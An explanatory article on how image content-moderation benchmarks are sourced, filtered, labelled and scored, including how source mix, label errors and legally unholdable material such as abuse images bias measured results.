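# Sourcing and filtering images for safety benchmarks: candidate pools, case filtering and source bias

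## What are a candidate pool, a filter and source bias?

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and deciding whether to leave them up, put them behind a warning or an age limit, or take them down. Large platforms increasingly automate this work, and the rules that the software has to apply are long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the policy of Bluesky, a social network, and more than 26,000 in Meta's.

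A moderation benchmark measures how well a system applies such rules. Its makers assemble a fixed set of images, or of posts that combine images with text, and settle the correct decision for each. The system then gives its own decision on every item, and the makers count the disagreements. Some systems are small classifiers that output only "safe" or "unsafe". Others are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text.

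A case is one item that a benchmark scores, together with its labels. Good cases are hard to find because most of what people post is harmless. When Majumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 Bluesky posts at random and labelled them by hand, only 2.7% broke the policy. At that rate, finding 1,000 violations would require labelling about 37,000 posts. Benchmark makers therefore usually start with a candidate pool, a large stock of images gathered from places where harmful ones are more likely to appear, and cut it down with filters. A filter is any rule, model or human review that removes candidates before the makers fix the final set, and its retention rate is the share of candidates it keeps.

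A system's score on a benchmark depends partly on where the benchmark's makers looked for images and which ones they discarded. Source bias is a distortion of the benchmark's results caused by which sources supplied its images. A source can be a website, a platform, an existing dataset or an image generator.

### From policy to final case

Benchmark makers start with a content policy, because without one no image has a correct answer, and divide it into harm categories. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of single images, uses eleven categories from the content policy of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, including hate, violence, self-harm and spam. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer division. It reduces 186 statements from the public rules of large platforms to 93 "atomic rules", each a single condition that a reviewer can check against a post.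 One rule prohibits content that mocks sexual violence, and another lifts the prohibition if the person posting wants to condemn the violence.

The categories then guide the search for candidates. Qu and colleagues split their category definitions into search terms and had a language model add more, for a total of 158 keywords. They used these to search LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion captioned images from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of images that people made with text-to-image generators. After they removed duplicates, 12,932 candidates remained.

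Larger pools need more automated filtering. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) began with over 200 million photographs from the internet and added images from seven generators. Software then discarded pictures that were too big, small, bright, dark or blurred, merged near-duplicates, and kept only images that resembled written descriptions of risky scenes. *SafeVision* (2025) also filtered by vote. A classifier first sorted images from LAION-400M, an earlier web collection, into ten unsafe categories, and an image stayed in the dataset only if four VLMs all agreed that it belonged in its category.

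Labelling comes next, and it often removes images too. In UnsafeBench, two authors independently marked each image as safe, unsafe or "not applicable" (too blurry or illegible to judge), and a third broke ties. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Wang and colleagues had two models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, label the images and discarded every image on which the models disagreed.

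Last, the makers choose which labelled items become cases. Qu and colleagues dropped the 2,786 "not applicable" images and kept the other 10,146. Lu and colleagues went from a pool of about 27,954 images to 2,166 cases. Their experts removed 86 candidate cases because they could find no stable reading of the policy for them. The SafeAtlas benchmark consists of 5,000 items that its makers held back from their training data, so the test and training sets share the same sources and filters.

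The resemblance filter in SafeAtlas-VL, like many of these pipelines, relies on CLIP similarity. CLIP is a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million images with their accompanying texts (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a vector, a list of numbers of the same fixed length. A training batch of N images and their N texts has N² possible pairings. Training adjusts both encoders so that the vectors of the N true pairs point in similar directions and those of the N² − N false pairs do not. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is calculated by scaling both to length 1, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. The score can compare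 an image with a text or with another image. Wang and colleagues treated two images as duplicates above 0.95 and an image as relevant to a description above 0.3. These thresholds differ so much because scores between an image and a text are far lower than scores between two images. The score measures resemblance rather than harm, so a still from an action film and a news photograph of a shooting may both score well against "a man firing into a crowd".

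### Images alone and images with text

Each case in UnsafeBench is an image without accompanying text, so the label has to depend only on what the image shows. Posts on real platforms usually include text as well, which can change the label. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) gives the familiar example of "love the way you smell today", which is friendly on its own but not over a photograph of a skunk. Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLSU*, an Apple benchmark of 8,187 samples, that tests which judge the image and text separately miss this kind of harm altogether.

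A benchmark can require a system to use both the image and the text of a meme. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) took hateful memes and replaced either the image or the text, changing as little as possible, to make them no longer hateful. A system that reads only the text gives the same answer to two memes with the same words, so it must get one wrong if only one is hateful.

How often a decision requires both the text and the image depends on the set. Lu and colleagues recorded for each of their cases whether the text alone, the image alone, and the two together contained enough evidence for a decision under the policy. In only 2.5% of cases were the two sufficient together when neither was sufficient alone. In 17.4%, the image alone seemed sufficient, the text alone did not, and the two together were insufficient, which shows that adding text can also make a case less certain. Their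 set deliberately includes many undecidable cases, so these shares can't be applied to ordinary posts.

Nothing in a picture of a skunk would make an image-only filter keep it. To get image-text cases of this kind, benchmark makers have to filter the image and text together, or choose the image first and then write the text.

### How a system is scored

All the usual scores are calculated from four counts. The table below shows the counts from a test in *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), in which an automatic judge checked 1,000 language model answers for safety violations. The arithmetic is the same for images.

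| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the policy | 63 | 20 (missed harm) | 83 |
| Permitted | 133 (over-flagging) | 784 | 917 |

- Prevalence is the share of items that break the policy: 83 of 1,000, or 8.3%.
- Recall is the share of violations that the judge catches: 63 of 83, or 0.76.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are violations: 63 of 196, or 0.32.
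- The false positive rate is the share of permitted items that the judge flags: 133 of 917, or 0.15.
- The error rate is the share of all items that it gets wrong: 153 of 1,000, or 15.3%.
- F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low whenever either of the two is low. Here it is 0.45.
- Macro-F1 works out an F1 for each class and takes the plain average. With "permitted" as the class to be found, F1 is 0.91, so Macro-F1 is 0.68.

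Lu and colleagues use Macro-F1 because their labels are unbalanced and the common class would dominate an ordinary average. According to *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019), two different formulas share the name "Macro-F1" and can rank the same classifiers differently; the average of the per-class F1 scores, as above, is the safer one.

Most of these numbers depend on prevalence, which can determine which system looks better. Collot and colleagues ran a second judge on the same 1,000 items. It caught 47 violations and wrongly flagged 69 permitted items, for an F1 of 0.47, slightly above the first judge's 0.45. If half of the items had broken the policy and each judge had kept its recall and false positive rate, the first judge would have scored higher, with an F1 of 0.80 against 0.69. Macro-F1 also depends on prevalence, because the denominator of each class's F1 includes the number of items that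 truly belong to that class, as the formula in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) shows.

Collot and colleagues instead recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations caught and the share of permitted items passed. It does not change with prevalence, and the first judge scores higher on it, 0.81 to 0.75. But they aim to pick judges for comparing models. A platform that wants to know what share of its removals would be mistakes still needs precision, measured at its own prevalence.

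A single score also doesn't show whether a system tends to miss violations or flag harmless content. On the random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues found that the platform's own moderation system had a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.12 and an F1 of 0.22. Everything it flagged was a violation, but it missed nearly nine in ten violations. The error rate would have been useless here, because a system that flags nothing is wrong on only 2.7% of those posts. In UnsafeBench's hate category, a small classifier called Q16 had a better F1 than the VLM GPT-4V (0.53 against 0.42). Q16 missed 31% of the hateful images and flagged 17% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4V missed 14% and flagged 43%.

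### How the mix of sources enters the score

Sort a benchmark's cases by source, and its error rate turns out to be a weighted average:

error = sum over sources of (share of final cases from the source × error on that source)

A source's share of the final cases is its number of candidates times its retention rate, divided by the total number of final cases. Of the two factors, only the retention rate is related to the system under test. The benchmark's makers set the number of candidates, partly when they assemble the pool and partly when they filter it.

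In an invented example, a pool holds 8,000 web photographs and 2,000 generated images, and the filters reject a much larger share of the photographs.

| Source (invented figures) | Candidates | Retention rate | Final cases | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web photographs | 8,000 | 5% | 400 | 10% |
| Generated images | 2,000 | 40% | 800 | 25% |

With sources weighted by their share of the pool, the model's error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 25% = 13%. On the finished benchmark, the same model's error is ⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 25% = 20%. The example assumes that filtering doesn't change the difficulty of the images within each source, but real filters often do.

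With two sources, the gap between the two results equals the change in one source's share times the difference in error between the sources. In the invented example, that is 47 percentage points times 0.15, or about 7 points. The gap is therefore small if the model's error is similar on both sources or if the filter removes similar fractions of each. In UnsafeBench, dropping the "not applicable" images removed 13% of the web pictures and 29% of the generated ones, which lowered the generated share from 55% to 50%. With the same 15-point difference in error, that would shift the result by about 0.7 points.

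The 13% error rate is no more accurate than the 20%. A pool's mix mostly reflects what its makers were able to collect, and whether it distorts the score depends on which images the score is meant to represent. On a platform where one image in twenty is generated, the same model would have an error rate of about 11%. If a source is missing from the pool, the model could fail on every image from it without affecting the score.

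Source bias can also distort comparisons between models, because their ranking can depend on the source. Qu and colleagues report that InstructBLIP, an open VLM, had a higher F1 than LLaVA, another open VLM, on web images (0.52 against 0.43) but a lower one on generated images (0.59 against 0.63). Overall F1 is not an average weighted by case share, as the error rate is, because its denominator depends on what each model flags, but it still changes with the mix of sources. The proportion of generated images in such a benchmark can therefore affect which of the two models scores higher overall.

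Source bias can also arise when images with different labels come from different sources. The training images for *Shieldstral* (2026), a moderation model, came partly from datasets of violating content and partly from separate datasets of clean or everyday pictures, because public image data for moderation are scarce. That is understandable for training, but a benchmark built this way would measure missed harm on one group of sources and over-flagging on another. It would also give a system a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but isn't what makes an image harmful. If all the violations came from low-resolution video stills and all the permitted images from stock photography, a system could score well by telling sharp pictures from blurry ones.

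## Where do candidate images come from?

Benchmark makers can get candidate images by searching the web, taking posts from a platform, buying or staging photographs, generating pictures with a model, or reusing someone else's dataset. Many benchmarks combine several of these methods. Each method makes some images easy to get and others nearly impossible to get, so the candidate pool has gaps even before filtering.

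### Web search and web-scale collections

To search for images, benchmark makers first turn the content policy into queries, as UnsafeBench did. They send the queries to a search engine or to a searchable index of a web-scale collection such as LAION, then download the top results and remove duplicates.

A language model can write the queries. For *T2ISafety*, a safety benchmark for image generators, Li, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o produce keywords for the toxicity and privacy categories. They then retrieved the best-matching images from LAION2B-en, the part of LAION-5B with English captions.

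For *ICM-Assistant*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) wrote much narrower queries. They split the rule for a single policy term, "sexy" content in material for children under 13, into attributes: how bare the body is, what the person is doing and where the camera points. They searched Google, Baidu and Bing for combinations such as "lower leg" and collected about 16,000 images for training and validation. Human moderators gave each combination a short description and a verdict. If the policy changes, they can relabel the same images by revising only the verdicts. Wu and colleagues did this for two rules, a strict one that limits clothing and bare skin and a looser one that restricts only sexualised positions.

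A query that repeats the name of a harm category tends to return typical examples of it. A search engine ranks images largely by how well the surrounding text matches the query, while an index based on CLIP ranks them by the similarity between the picture and the query. The top results for "violence" will therefore be pictures that somebody described with that word, or that look like what it usually describes, such as a raised fist or one man hitting another. People who post footage of a real beating rarely caption it "violence", and may instead add a joke, a nickname or nothing at all. Because benchmark makers download only the closest matches, they lose most of the unusual cases further down the list. A system could then detect nearly all of the benchmark's fistfights and still miss a quiet scene of someone being held against their will.

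This argument is based on how ranking works. Measuring the effect for a given category would require comparing the search results with posts that moderators removed under the same rule.

Search also returns images that only look like they belong to a category. *VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined a dataset of bloody scenes from social media and general websites and found pictures of red pigment and horror-themed artwork with no blood in them. Such images are easier to deal with than missing ones because a human reviewer can remove them.

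Narrow queries like those in ICM-Assistant find more than the typical example, since few people would picture a lower leg when they hear "sexy". But they only find combinations that somebody thought to list. Images are hard to find with any query if they have uninformative captions, are in private groups, or have already been taken down by the search engine or the hosting site. Web search cheaply supplies a great many real photographs in many styles, but usually without the posts in which they appeared, so it suits benchmarks of single images better than benchmarks of image-text posts.

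### Posts from a platform

Benchmark makers can collect whole posts from a social network, including the title, text, hashtags and pictures. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, gathered 50,000 public posts from RedNotes, a Chinese social network that belongs to their employer, Xiaohongshu. Their benchmark, MFO-RedNotes, covers one kind of harm, hostility between men and women, and sorts posts into four levels from safe to high risk.

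Labelling takes the most work in this route. Twenty professional moderators labelled the RedNotes posts in five rounds. In every round, a random 10% of the labels went through a double-blind check, and the moderators had to redo a batch unless agreement was above 95%. That threshold is far stricter than the moderate agreement behind UnsafeBench, though agreement was easier to reach because the moderators were applying one detailed policy in one domain.

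A set like this contains things that web search rarely finds: current slang, sarcasm, pictures that only make sense next to their captions, and harmless posts on the same sensitive topics. It also reflects the users and rules of a single platform. Each label applies to the whole post, so a violation may be entirely in the text, which makes the post a weak test of how well a system reads images.

Public posts also exclude whatever the platform's moderation removed before the collection date, which probably includes much of the most blatant material. How much is missing depends on how good that moderation is. Bluesky's own system missed most violations, so most of the violating posts would still be there. Researchers inside a company could add removed posts from its records, but Lu and colleagues describe their posts as publicly available. In describing the dataset, they name the platform and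 the topic but give no rule for selecting posts, so the share of risky posts in MFO-RedNotes can't be used to estimate the share on RedNotes.

Since violations are rare, benchmark makers often search within a platform instead of sampling it at random. Bao and colleagues did this on Memedroid, a site for sharing humorous images. They searched for words such as "Russia", "Israel", "Kinky" and "Dirty Mind" and collected 817 memes from May to September 2024. Two versions of their moderation system agreed that 337 of these broke the rule, and human annotators confirmed 259 as hateful. At least 32% of the memes were therefore violations, against 2.7% of the random Bluesky posts. The two platforms and rules differ too much for an exact comparison, but searching by keyword clearly saved a lot of labelling. It also limited the sample to that summer's wars and sexual innuendo, so hatred of disabled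 people, for example, could be included only by accident.

Bao and colleagues will not release the Memedroid images because of their ethics board's policy, so nobody else can use them to test a system or check the labels.

### Licensed and staged photographs

Paying for photographs solves the problem of permission. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* took memes from social media and rebuilt them with pictures from Getty Images, a photo agency, so that the result could be shared legally. A photographer can also stage a scene with actors who have agreed to appear. Staging gives the most control of any route because the same actor can hold a kitchen knife in one picture and a wooden spoon in another, in the same room.

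Stock photographs tend to be sharper, better lit and more deliberately composed than most posts. Agencies don't sell much of what content policies prohibit, and the worst of it can't be staged ethically. A meme that depends on a famous picture loses its meaning when a stock photograph replaces that picture. Many policies also treat acted violence differently from real violence. If every stabbing in a benchmark is staged, then either "unsafe" is the wrong label for those images or the benchmark rewards systems that can't tell acting from injury.

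### Images generated from prompts

Benchmark makers can use an image generator to produce rare content in any quantity without photographing a victim. Li and colleagues generated their own images in four main steps, and they give the shortage of real images in safety-related areas as a reason for doing so.

- They collected prompts from public datasets such as DiffusionDB and JourneyDB, which record what people have typed into image generators.
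- They removed near-duplicate prompts by comparing their embeddings (the vectors that a language model assigns to sentences), and dropped meaningless ones with text-matching rules. Several language models then voted on the category of each prompt. This left about 70,000 prompts.
- They set some of the prompts aside for testing image generators and fed the rest to several generators to make pictures.
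- Two people independently labelled each picture as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, gave its category. Where they disagreed, a third person labelled it too and the majority decided. The finished dataset has about 68,000 labelled images.

The last step matters because a prompt can't reliably label the image it produces. A generator can leave out part of the prompt, soften it, or produce a disturbing image from a harmless prompt. It can also produce an image that nobody can interpret, which is more common among UnsafeBench's generated images than among its web images.

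Whoever writes the prompts also shapes the pool. Prompts from public logs record what users of image generators wanted to see, and those users are a different population from people who post abuse on social networks. Wu and colleagues instead had software write 1,000 prompts from the text of their rule, and made 13,140 images with SDXL, an open generator released in 2023. With about 13 images per prompt, the set contains far fewer distinct ideas than images. Prompts written from a rule also have the same weakness as search queries based on category names: they describe the harm in the policy's own terms.

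Generated pools are short of images that generators draw badly or refuse to draw. Depending on the model, these can include legible text, screenshots, shaky phone footage and the most extreme content. The pools also become outdated, since a system that handles SDXL's style well may do worse on a newer model's output. Some of T2ISafety's held-out test images come from prompts excluded from training, which tests whether a classifier can handle new subjects but not whether it can handle a generator absent from its training data.

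### Reusing existing datasets

The easiest way to get candidate images is to reuse ones that other researchers have already found and labelled. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) built the VLGuard dataset this way in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. VLGuard is used to train VLMs to refuse harmful requests about images and to test whether they do, so it isn't strictly a moderation benchmark, but a moderation benchmark can be assembled the same way. They chose five datasets that together covered their harm categories, then took training images from the datasets' training parts and test images from their test parts.

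| Source of VLGuard's images | What it contains | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Alert | Flickr photographs with "private" or "public" labels | 900 | 400 |
| Hateful Memes | Memes constructed for research | 500 | 200 |
| Harmful Political Memes | Real memes about politics | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful Object Dataset | Weapons, blood, alcohol, cigarettes, rude gestures and similar | 300 | 200 |
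| Bad Ads | Clickbait and deceptive advertisements | 200 | 100 |
| Total | | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The datasets' old labels did not reliably indicate harm, since a photograph can be too private to publish without being harmful, and not every picture of a cigarette is harmful. Zong and colleagues therefore had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, judge whether each image was harmful and classify it by type of harm. A dataset's original topic is evidently a poor guide to which categories its images will fall into under a new policy. In the test set, GPT-4V judged 442 images unsafe. The largest group was sexually explicit content, with 111 images, although none of the five datasets is a collection of pornography. Only 18 images counted as disinformation, although 100 came from a collection of deceptive advertisements.

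Relabeling existing datasets doesn't change the images in them. Most of VLGuard's images about race or sex discrimination probably come from its two meme datasets, and most of its privacy violations from Flickr photographs. If so, a model with a low score on discrimination may just be bad at reading memes. The benchmark would need hateful photographs without text to show whether the model has trouble with memes or with recognizing discrimination. GPT-4V's labeling mistakes also become part of the answer key.

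#### Errors in the labels

Benchmark makers who reuse images with their existing labels also inherit the labeling errors. Bao and colleagues found many such errors while testing VModA, their moderation system, which has a VLM describe an image in stages and a language model check the descriptions against a rule. They had people rejudge images from public test sets when the system disagreed with the official label. Three of the authors checked the pornographic and bloody images. For the memes, 80 annotators with experience in security and content safety did the checking, and at least two had to agree on each verdict.

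| Test set | Images tested | Disagreements checked | Labels judged wrong | Wrong labels as a share of all images tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 8,595 | 82 | 62 | at least 0.7% |
| Blood | 1,305 | 43 | 30 | at least 2.3% |
| Hateful Memes (a subset) | 2,000 | 489 | 356 | at least 17.8% |
| Harmeme (memes about COVID-19) | 3,544 | 683 | 525 | at least 14.8% |

The annotators judged roughly three quarters of the checked labels wrong, but that is not the error rate of the datasets, because Bao and colleagues checked only suspicious images. For the memes, these were images where the system disagreed with the label when running on at least three of four VLMs. For pornography and blood, the table covers only images with a "violation" label that the system had passed. The last column divides the number of wrong labels by the number of all images tested. If the annotators were right,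 this is a lower bound on the error rate, because some of the unchecked labels may be wrong too.

How the images were collected explains some of these errors. Many of the images wrongly labelled pornographic were frames from pornographic videos, and they were given the video's label even when they showed nothing explicit. The datasets' publishers also told Bao and colleagues that keyword searches had let in irrelevant images that nobody filtered out, and that standards had changed since the labelling.

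The count for Harmeme probably includes both mistaken labels and labels that were judged by a different standard. Bao and colleagues applied Facebook's definition of hate speech to both meme datasets because they considered the definitions similar. That definition covers attacks on people for characteristics such as ethnicity, religion or disability. Harmeme labels memes as harmful, which can be a broader category, so a meme could be correctly labelled harmful without meeting Facebook's definition. The annotators had also trained on images where VModA's output matched the original labels, which may have made them more likely to agree with VModA on difficult images. However, the maintainers of two datasets have confirmed corrections.

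Even with these doubts, the Hateful Memes figures are large enough to affect how one reads a score. A system that gave the annotators' verdict on all 2,000 memes would have an error rate of at least 17.8% against the official labels. Most of these errors would look like over-flagging, because the annotators considered 293 of the 356 disputed memes hateful when the official label was "not hateful". Small differences between two good systems on such a test set could come entirely from one repeating the official labels more often.

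Labels can become outdated quickly. To simulate a policy change, Lu and colleagues added four exemptions to the rules for MFO-RedNotes, including ones for general legal information and factual statements about one individual. This changed 10,000 of the 50,000 labels without any change to the posts. Their model, fine-tuned for the task, correctly identified 76.6% of posts under the original policy and 65.6% under the revised one, averaged over the four risk levels. Anyone who reuses a moderation dataset therefore needs to know which version of which policy its labels follow.

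### Combining several routes

Benchmark makers can fill the gaps in one route with images from another. ICM-Assistant uses four of the five. Its training and validation images come from search engines, and it has separate test sets for user-uploaded advertisements and SDXL-generated images. Wu and colleagues also tested their models on NudeNet, an existing dataset of pornographic and neutral pictures. The separate test sets show how a model does on each source. The table below gives the accuracy of three open VLMs before training on the new data.

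| Test set | Images | Share that breaks the rule | LLaVA-v1.5 | Qwen-VL | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 10,740 | 86.6% | 89.6% | 94.1% | 82.8% |
| SDXL images | 13,140 | 91.3% | 94.0% | 71.2% | 95.3% |
| NudeNet | 18,516 | 74.8% | 92.3% | 88.3% | 91.6% |

The share of violating images differs by source but is very high in all three. Wu and colleagues say they kept the ratio in the advertisement set to simulate real conditions. A strict rule for young children will catch more than Bluesky's policy does, but it is hard to believe that 86.6% of images on an ordinary platform would violate it. On this set, a system that flagged every image would beat mPLUG-Owl2. LLaVA-v1.5 made about 1,117 errors on the advertisements, of which only 1,443 were permitted, so its accuracy is consistent with wrongly flagging anywhere from none to 77% of the permitted images.

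Qwen-VL was the best of the three models on advertisements and by far the worst on generated images, where its accuracy was 23 points lower. If it had kept the same recall and false positive rate on both sets, the rise in prevalence from 86.6% to 91.3% could have changed its accuracy by at most 5 points, so at least 18 points of the drop must come from the images themselves.

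## Which images are missing from the pools, and what goes untested?

Combining sources fills many gaps, but some images are missing from every pool. Researchers cannot legally hold some images, platforms delete others before anyone can collect them, and many harmful pictures circulate only in private messages. Harmless images can be missing too, usually because nobody thought to collect them.

### Images that researchers may not hold

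Most countries make it a crime to create, possess or share child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so an open benchmark can't include it. The UK's Protection of Children Act 1978 also covers "pseudo-photographs", computer-made images that look like photographs, so generated images can't be used there instead. A lawyer interviewed for Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that it doesn't matter whether such an image shows an actual child. A system could therefore miss all CSAM without lowering its score on an open benchmark.

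Illegal images get into candidate pools. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, the collection that supplied images for UnsafeBench and T2ISafety. He relied mainly on hashes, short codes computed from an image, which can be checked against child protection organisations' lists of hashes of known abuse images. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can also match a resized or recompressed copy. Thiel also used classifiers and similarity searches, which can find images that aren't on any list.

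The researchers did not view the abuse images, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* counts 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties validated 1,008. That is about one validated instance per 5.8 million links.

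LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it in December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the UK's Internet Watch Foundation, and with hashes from Thiel, then removed 2,236 links. The matches from the three sources add up to more than that (2,861), presumably because some links matched more than one list. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably already dead. But the bound covers only images that these sources knew about, and LAION's cryptographic hashes would miss an altered copy of a known image.

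LAION also removed many images that weren't on any list. It dropped about 65 million image-text pairs that had both suspicious keywords and a score above 0.95 from a classifier for sexual content. For a stricter version, "research-safe", it lowered the threshold to 0.45 and dropped about 176 million pairs, or 3% of the original. Benchmark makers who search the stricter version will find far fewer lawful sexual images, which they need to test which nudity a system allows.

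A pool assembled for research on sexual content is much more likely to contain abuse images. The NudeNet dataset has more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported nearly 680 images in it that the centre knew or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 showed victims the authorities had already identified or knew of. The 680 images make up roughly one in 1,000 of the dataset, thousands of times the validated rate in LAION-5B, though the two searches used different methods and counted different things. The centre did not search for abuse images it didn't already know of, so there may be more.

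The website Academic Torrents had offered NudeNet for download since June 2019 and removed the images after the centre sent it a notice. By then, more than 250 academic works had cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 the centre examined, 13 had used the images themselves. ICM-Assistant also tested on images from NudeNet. The centre did not report where in the collection the abuse images were, so it is unclear whether that test set included any.

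#### Intimate images shared without consent

Similar barriers apply to sexual images of adults created or shared without their consent. Sharing them was already illegal under English law, and creating or requesting one has been a crime in the UK since 6 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks*. Publishing a benchmark of such images would repeat the harm to the people in them.

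Even if the law made an exception for research, labellers couldn't tell from an image alone whether it was shared with consent. A photograph that a couple published willingly can look the same as one that a former partner leaked. Web-scale pools almost certainly contain leaked images, which their makers will have filed under ordinary nudity. A platform therefore can't infer from a good score on nudity whether a system can find intimate images shared without consent. To find them, a system would need information from outside the image, such as a complaint from the person shown.

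#### What authorised testers may do

UK law now allows some exceptions. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, set out the government's view in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies could not lawfully check whether their AI models would produce abuse images, or ran a serious legal risk if they tried, so they couldn't tell whether their safeguards worked. He proposed a "technology testing defence" for people whom the Secretary of State authorises. The defence also covers extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent.

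The defence became part of the Crime and Policing Act in April 2026, but the Act doesn't itself authorise anyone. According to the UK Government's *Supplementary delegated powers memorandum* (2025), it lets the Secretary of State make regulations, which Parliament must first approve in draft. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that tests what an image generator can produce. The wording of the regulations will probably determine whether the defence also covers testing a moderation system on real abuse images. Either way, the defence protects only authorised testers, so it can't make an open benchmark lawful.

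Section 72 of the same law, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, rules out another option by making it an offence to make or possess an image generator adapted for producing child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years, although the section was not in force when the Act passed.

### Testing on lawful substitutes

To recognise an abuse image that is on no hash list, a system must judge at least whether the image is sexual and whether it shows a child. Researchers can test the second judgement on lawful pictures. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, using images from Conceptual Captions, a Google collection of about 3.3 million captioned web pictures. They used software to discard pictures without people, then drew 10,000 of the remaining 951,217 at random.

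Two of the researchers labelled each picture by whether anyone in it appeared to be under 18. They included drawings, statues and partly visible bodies, because many rules also apply to these. They found a child in 1,675 pictures and none in 8,262, and set aside 63 they could not agree on. They then tested a language model that read only the captions, a commercial service that estimates ages from faces, and a combination of the two that reported a child if either did.

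| Detector | Share of pictures with a child that it found | Share of pictures without a child that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, from captions | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Amazon Rekognition, from faces | 64.1% | 5.1% |
| Either of the two | 75.3% | 8.2% |

Even the combination missed a quarter of the pictures with children. Captions often don't mention a child who is in the picture, and Amazon's service found no face in 15.5% of the pictures with children. Its recall therefore couldn't exceed 84.5% at any sensitivity, and at the setting that reached 84.5% it also flagged 72.1% of the pictures without children.

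These results and a nudity detector's score are not enough to work out what share of abuse images a system using both detectors would catch. Suppose that the nudity detector has a recall of 90% (an invented figure) and that the system reports an image only if both detectors respond. If their mistakes are independent, the system would catch 0.90 × 0.753, or about 68%, of abuse images. Depending on how much their mistakes overlap, the true figure could be anywhere from 65% to 75%.

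But this calculation assumes that each detector works as well on abuse images as on the lawful pictures used to test it, which is doubtful. Of the nearly 680 images in NudeNet, about 200 focused on a child's body in a way that probably left the face out of the frame. A detector that needs a face would fail on those. Abuse images are also unlikely to have tidy captions. Kireev and colleagues point out that the captions in Conceptual Captions are unusually good, so caption-based methods will do worse elsewhere. Testing on lawful images therefore probably overstates how much abuse material a system would catch, though we can't tell by how much from those images alone. Such a test is more useful for finding weaknesses, since a system that can't recognise a child from behind at a beach is unlikely to do better on harder pictures.

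Hash matching doesn't fill this gap either. It recognises known images very reliably and can be checked without anybody looking at them, but it can't classify new ones. For a more direct test, an organisation that may lawfully hold abuse images could run a moderation system on them in private and publish only the error counts. Other researchers could then compare systems without access to the images, but they would have to trust the organisation's labels and its choice of cases.

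### Deleted posts, private messages and dead links

Any set of public posts, including the RedNotes posts, lacks what the platform has already removed, and this gap is likely to grow. Services that use hash matching can automatically block a known illegal image before anyone sees it. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, wants more services to do this and some to use automated tools to detect unknown abuse images as well. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*, the new duties are expected from early 2027 if Parliament approves them.

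These deletions probably make other moderation systems look worse. In an invented example, users upload 1,000 violating images, and the platform's own system deletes the 700 most blatant. Researchers collect the other 300 for the benchmark. A new system that would catch 95% of the blatant images and 60% of the rest has a recall of 84.5% on all uploads but only 60% on the benchmark. The platform's own system caught 70% of the uploads, but its recall on the benchmark would be about zero, because the benchmark contains only images that it missed.

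This is an inference from how deletion works, and it assumes that platforms mostly delete images that are easy to recognise. If a platform relies on user complaints instead, it may delete the images that many people happened to see, and the remaining posts could be easier or harder to recognise than the deleted ones. Finding out which would require the platform's own records.

Private messages are harder still to get. The factsheet on the UK law mentions offenders who share abuse images in closed messaging groups, and end-to-end encryption prevents even the platform from reading many messages. Private messages also carry less extreme harms, such as unwanted nude pictures or a humiliating photograph passed around a school class. These pictures are often harmful because of who sent them to whom, which a public post can't reproduce. Leaving them out could raise or lower a system's score. A system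 might easily recognise an unwanted nude picture as nudity but have no way to tell it from one the recipient asked for.

Some benchmarks also lose images after publication. Their makers release a list of links rather than the images themselves, and each user downloads whatever is still online. When Kireev and colleagues downloaded Conceptual Captions in September 2024, six years after its publication, they could get only about 68% of the images. They released their own dataset as links too, so that people can have their pictures taken down. They added a cryptographic and a perceptual hash for each image so that users can check whether a link still leads to the same picture.

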